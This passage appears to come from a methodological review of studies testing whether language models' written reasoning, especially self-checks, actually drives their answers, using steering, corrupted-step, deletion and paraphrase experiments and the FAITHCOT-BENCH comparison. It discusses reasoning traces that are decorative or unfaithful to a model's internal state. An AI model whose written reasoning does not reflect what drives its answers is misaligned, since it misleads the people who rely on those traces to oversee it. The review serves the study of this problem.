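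In the first test, the model had answered correctly despite a corrupted step, and steering was supposed to make it follow the error. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this turned 50 to 56 per cent of right answers wrong, against 2 to 4 per cent for a random vector of the same size. That is a good matched control and a convincing difference. In the second test, a corrupted step had misled the model, and steering in the opposite direction was supposed to make the model disregard it. This repaired 35 to 91 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the set of problems, but the random vector repaired 21 to 77 per cent. (Each figure is for whichever layer worked best, which flatters every method.)

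The last test was of checks, and used cases in which every sentence of a correct check had scored below 0.005, the earlier text was wrong, and the model gave a wrong answer. Steering the model towards the check corrected the answer in at best about 51 per cent of these cases. The researchers report no comparison with a random vector for this test, and since every answer started out wrong, any disturbance could only raise the number of correct answers. A random change should help less when it falls on a correct check than on a misleading step, so most of the 51 per cent may well be a real effect of steering towards the check, but confirming this would require the missing comparison.

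At the start of this experiment, the models answered incorrectly even though they had an error to catch and a correct check in their trace. This result is more informative than the recovery rate. It doesn't depend on the steering, though it does depend on the forced answer.

### Answers that never change

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* examines the model's activations as well as its text. At each step, the researchers estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly from its current internal state, and compare this with whether the text has stated the answer yet. They recorded 168,302 mismatches, of which 58 per cent were "confabulated" steps, where the model seemed to have settled on an answer internally but kept writing.

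The committed answer never changed during any of the 1,704 verification steps in the 314 traces examined. The paper takes this as evidence that the steps are vacuous.

The definition of a confabulated step largely guarantees this result. A mismatch counts as confabulated only if the answer's probability moves by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The 314 traces average 5.4 such steps each, and the answer's average probability across the steps was 0.851. If all 5.4 steps lowered the probability by the maximum allowed, it would fall by about 0.11, to 0.74, and the answer would stay the same. An answer could change only if its probability was already close to the threshold. A step that strongly affected the answer would produce a large jump in probability, which the researchers' rules classify as "hidden reasoning" instead.

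A second problem is that the tracked probability is for the *correct* answer. When it is high, the model is already right, so a check at that point has no error to correct.

In 90.1 per cent of the steps, the probability moved by less than 0.001, a twentieth of the limit, so most of the steps were much flatter than the definition required. This supports the paper's broader claim that models often have an answer available before they write it down. It isn't evidence about checks in particular, because the researchers didn't record which of the 1,704 steps were checks.

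Two further experiments in the paper have better controls. In the first, the researchers cut each of 2,088 traces at a confabulated step, at a neighbouring step and at a random step, and forced an answer after each cut. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher at the confabulated step than at the neighbouring step, and 7.8 points higher than at the random step. The researchers took this as confirmation that the confabulated steps are vacuous. But they always chose the confabulated step where the correct answer's probability was highest, so a forced answer there should be right more often whether or not the later text is useful. To test usefulness, they would need to compare accuracy with that of the uncut trace. On the competition mathematics problems, the advantage over the neighbouring step disappeared (−0.3 points).

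The second experiment is stronger. The researchers replaced the text of a confabulated step with text of equal length from another trace and left everything else in place. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the same replacement at a neighbouring step and 2.1 at a random step. The comparison edits match the tested edit in length and kind and were made in the same trace, which is rare in such studies. But replacing even a random step lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, probably because the later text still contained the answer, so this test could hardly have detected a useful check. On one set of logic puzzles, the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

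### Bypass, correction and propagation

The experiments so far ask whether a model uses a check that is already in its trace. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ask whether a model produces one when it meets an error. They took 7,691 correct traces by Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step in each of several copies, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. This is close to the adding-mistakes test, with a more detailed reading of what happens next. They sorted the 21,238 continuations into three groups:

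- *bypass*, where the model carries on with correct reasoning as if the error weren't there
- *correction*, where it points out the error and recovers
- *propagation*, where it ends with a wrong answer

| Task set | Accuracy with no edit | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
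| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish bypassing the edited step from correcting it, because the model gives its original answer in both cases. On the exam questions, nearly half of the unchanged answers came with a correction, which means the model had read the step closely enough to reject it.

Reading the continuations only partly separates bypass from silent correction. If a step says that somebody buys 7 apples where the problem says 3, and the model goes on to compute with 3, it may have skipped the step or silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that ended in the right answer, and the share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent across four versions of the instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4 per cent of them, but they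 read 86 of the published corrections as bypass and only 13 of the published bypasses as corrections. The 36.3 per cent in the table is therefore probably too high. The split between propagation and the rest is much more reliable, as the annotators agreed on it every time.

### Does difficulty make models follow their errors?

Jia and Mu's main conclusion is that written reasoning becomes more influential as tasks get harder for the model. The model can solve easy problems without relying on what it has written, but it depends on that reasoning for hard ones.

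The three rates of propagation don't establish this by themselves. Jia and Mu kept only traces that had reached the right answer, and some of those problems would fail on a rerun with no edit. If s is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one run, the expected failure rate of that rerun is:

1 − E[s²]/E[s] ≤ 1 − E[s]

The model's ordinary error rates on the three task sets were 13.5, 25.2 and 42.1 per cent, all higher than the corresponding propagation rates of 3.9, 22.3 and 40.9 per cent. So the edits could in principle have caused all of these failures just by making the model continue differently, even if the error itself had no effect. In practice, failures unrelated to the error were probably much rarer than ordinary errors, because the model continued from a correct opening. A reasoning-trained model in the same study solved 20.2 per cent of the puzzles but went wrong after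 only 16.8 per cent of the edits. Paraphrasing each step and letting the model continue freely would have measured the rate of unrelated failures directly.

Other comparisons in the study are harder to explain away. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time, while inserting a false statement in words did so 18.6 per cent of the time. Fresh failures should be roughly as common after either edit, so most of the 46-point gap must come from the model using the wrong number. On the grade-school problems, the same kind of number change led to a wrong answer only 3.9 per cent of the time. The size of the change made little difference, as adding 1 to a number led to wrong answers about as often as doubling it.

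The puzzle figures also have a scoring fault. When the annotators reread a sample of puzzle answers that the software had marked wrong, they judged 40 per cent to be right, mostly where the answer was a word or an option letter. By their judgement, the propagation rate for puzzles in a small random sample was 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under the published labels. This was still higher than the 15 per cent for exam questions and 0 per cent for word problems, so the trend is in the same direction but less steep.

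The reasoning-trained model, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, may be the most relevant to verification. Its propagation rates were 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 per cent, far below Gemma's on the last two task sets. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned in training. That is plausible, but the evidence is the share of corrections, which depends on the judge's instructions.

Jia and Mu also tried steering, which mostly failed. Adding a single direction to Gemma's activations turned no bypass into an error in 726 generations, and a stronger version with eight directions changed only 14 of 57 propagation cases. Both results are well below the 50 per cent or more that Zhao and colleagues found. Jia and Mu let the model continue writing, which may have given it room to recover, while Zhao and colleagues forced an answer. The two studies also used different models and directions,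 so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

### How well do edit tests agree with human labels?

If edit tests measured whether a trace reflects the model's reasoning, they should agree with careful human judgements on the same traces. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts label more than 1,000 traces by four models as faithful or unfaithful, and then scored eleven automatic methods against those labels. Four of the methods edit the trace. (A fifth shuffles the answer options, which edits the question.)

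The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged traces that are truly unfaithful (precision, P) with the share of unfaithful traces that get flagged (recall, R) as 2PR/(P + R). Averaged over the benchmark's four question sets, they come out as follows:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
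| Adding mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Removing steps | 40 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| Early answering | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Paraphrasing | 45 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| Language model as judge | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

Adding mistakes had the highest average score of the edits, 45, compared with 32 for guessing. Removing steps, the edit closest to deleting a check, averaged 36 and scored below guessing in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Individual scores varied widely. On the same biology questions, removing steps scored 66.7 for Gemini and 13.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

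A method that flagged every trace as unfaithful would have a higher F1 than any of the four edits achieves on average. In the benchmark's breakdown, 389 of 1,183 traces are unfaithful, so that method would have a precision of 33 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 of about 50.

The labels aren't a direct record of what the models did, so disagreement with them doesn't show that the edit tests are broken. Shen and colleagues say that a model's internal reasoning can't be observed, so their experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, most often a skipped step. A deletion test can't detect a skipped step because there is no text to delete. An expert would judge a redundant but well-written check faithful, while an edit test would show that changing it doesn't affect the answer. Both results would be correct, because they measure different things. The language-model judge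 may score highest partly because it reads the same text the experts read. The study dropped cases on which the experts couldn't agree, so the remaining labels favour clear examples.

The two benchmarks also rank the tests differently. Zaman and Srivastava, who built pairs of models with known differences, found early answering more reliable than adding mistakes, but the order is reversed here. Neither benchmark labels individual checks, so neither measures how accurate an edit test is for a single verification step.

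### Removing, suppressing and adding checks

Researchers can also judge checks by removing them and measuring how much accuracy the model keeps. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the pruned trace. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps made it fall quickly. Both conditions remove the same number of steps, which rules out trace length as the cause. But later steps tend to score higher and are the most likely to contain the result. The model may therefore be able to read the answer from the pruned trace even if the remaining steps would not have been enough to produce it.

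Training avoids that objection because the model then has to write its own shorter traces. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 pruned traces. On new competition problems, its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent while its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and on grade-school problems its accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent. The abstract reports a 66 per cent reduction in tokens, but these counts show a reduction of a third; 488 is 67 per cent of 732. The study lacks a comparison model trained on traces with a random half removed, which matters because any training on short, correct solutions might have helped. The pruning also removed steps of every kind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing checks.

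Long and colleagues found that most rechecks on mathematics only confirmed earlier work, and they argue for suppressing the checks that are likely to be unnecessary. The loss of accuracy depends on which checks the method suppresses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rechecks would correct an error. A method that suppresses 80 of the 100, including only 2 of the useful ones, loses 2 correct answers, while suppressing 80 at random loses 8 on average. If accuracy holds up under selective suppression, that is a good reason to use the method, but it shows that unnecessary checks can be predicted. Suppressing the same number at random would test whether checks matter.

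The effect of adding checks has varied by model. In an appendix, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes appending "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and letting the model write a correction pass, on 40 problems per task set. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.0 points for one model, 9.6 for another, and 3.2 and 0.7 for the other two.

The largest gains look suspicious. On 40 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0 to 40 per cent. Guessing would get all 40 wrong only about once in 100,000 attempts, so the first pass probably had missing or unreadable answers, and the second may have supplied some. The experiment also didn't include a second pass that left out any mention of verification. That comparison matters because Tao and Yin's agents did at least as well with a plain second attempt as with an instruction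 to verify. On one set of logic puzzles, the added check lowered Llama's accuracy from 87.5 to 65.0 per cent, so a check can do harm even when the original answer was correct.

### What stands and what is open

None of these studies combined an error for the check to catch, a free continuation and a matched edit to a step that does no checking. Their firm findings are therefore narrower than their published conclusions.

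| Finding | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can answer wrongly despite a correct check in its trace | Holds for forced answers | Free rollouts from the same cases, and a count of how often it happens |
| Roughly 30 to 60 per cent of steps are decorative on competition mathematics | Unresolved for checks | The score's underlying probabilities, reported for checks alone |
| The committed answer never changes during confabulated steps | Mostly follows from how the researchers selected the steps | Checks chosen by their text, including some after wrong answers |
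| Replacing the text of those steps costs less than replacing nearby text | Holds, with very small effects | The same test with the later answer text removed |
| Harder tasks bring more wrong answers after a corrupted step | Holds in direction, uncertain in size | A paraphrase baseline and corrected scoring |
| Models correct errors rather than bypass them | Unresolved | A measure of silent correction that doesn't rely on a judge's instructions |
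| Edit tests agree only weakly with expert labels | Holds for whole traces | Labels for individual checks, based on more than the text |
| Models can lose many steps without losing accuracy | Holds for steps chosen by their scores | Random removal of the same number of checks |
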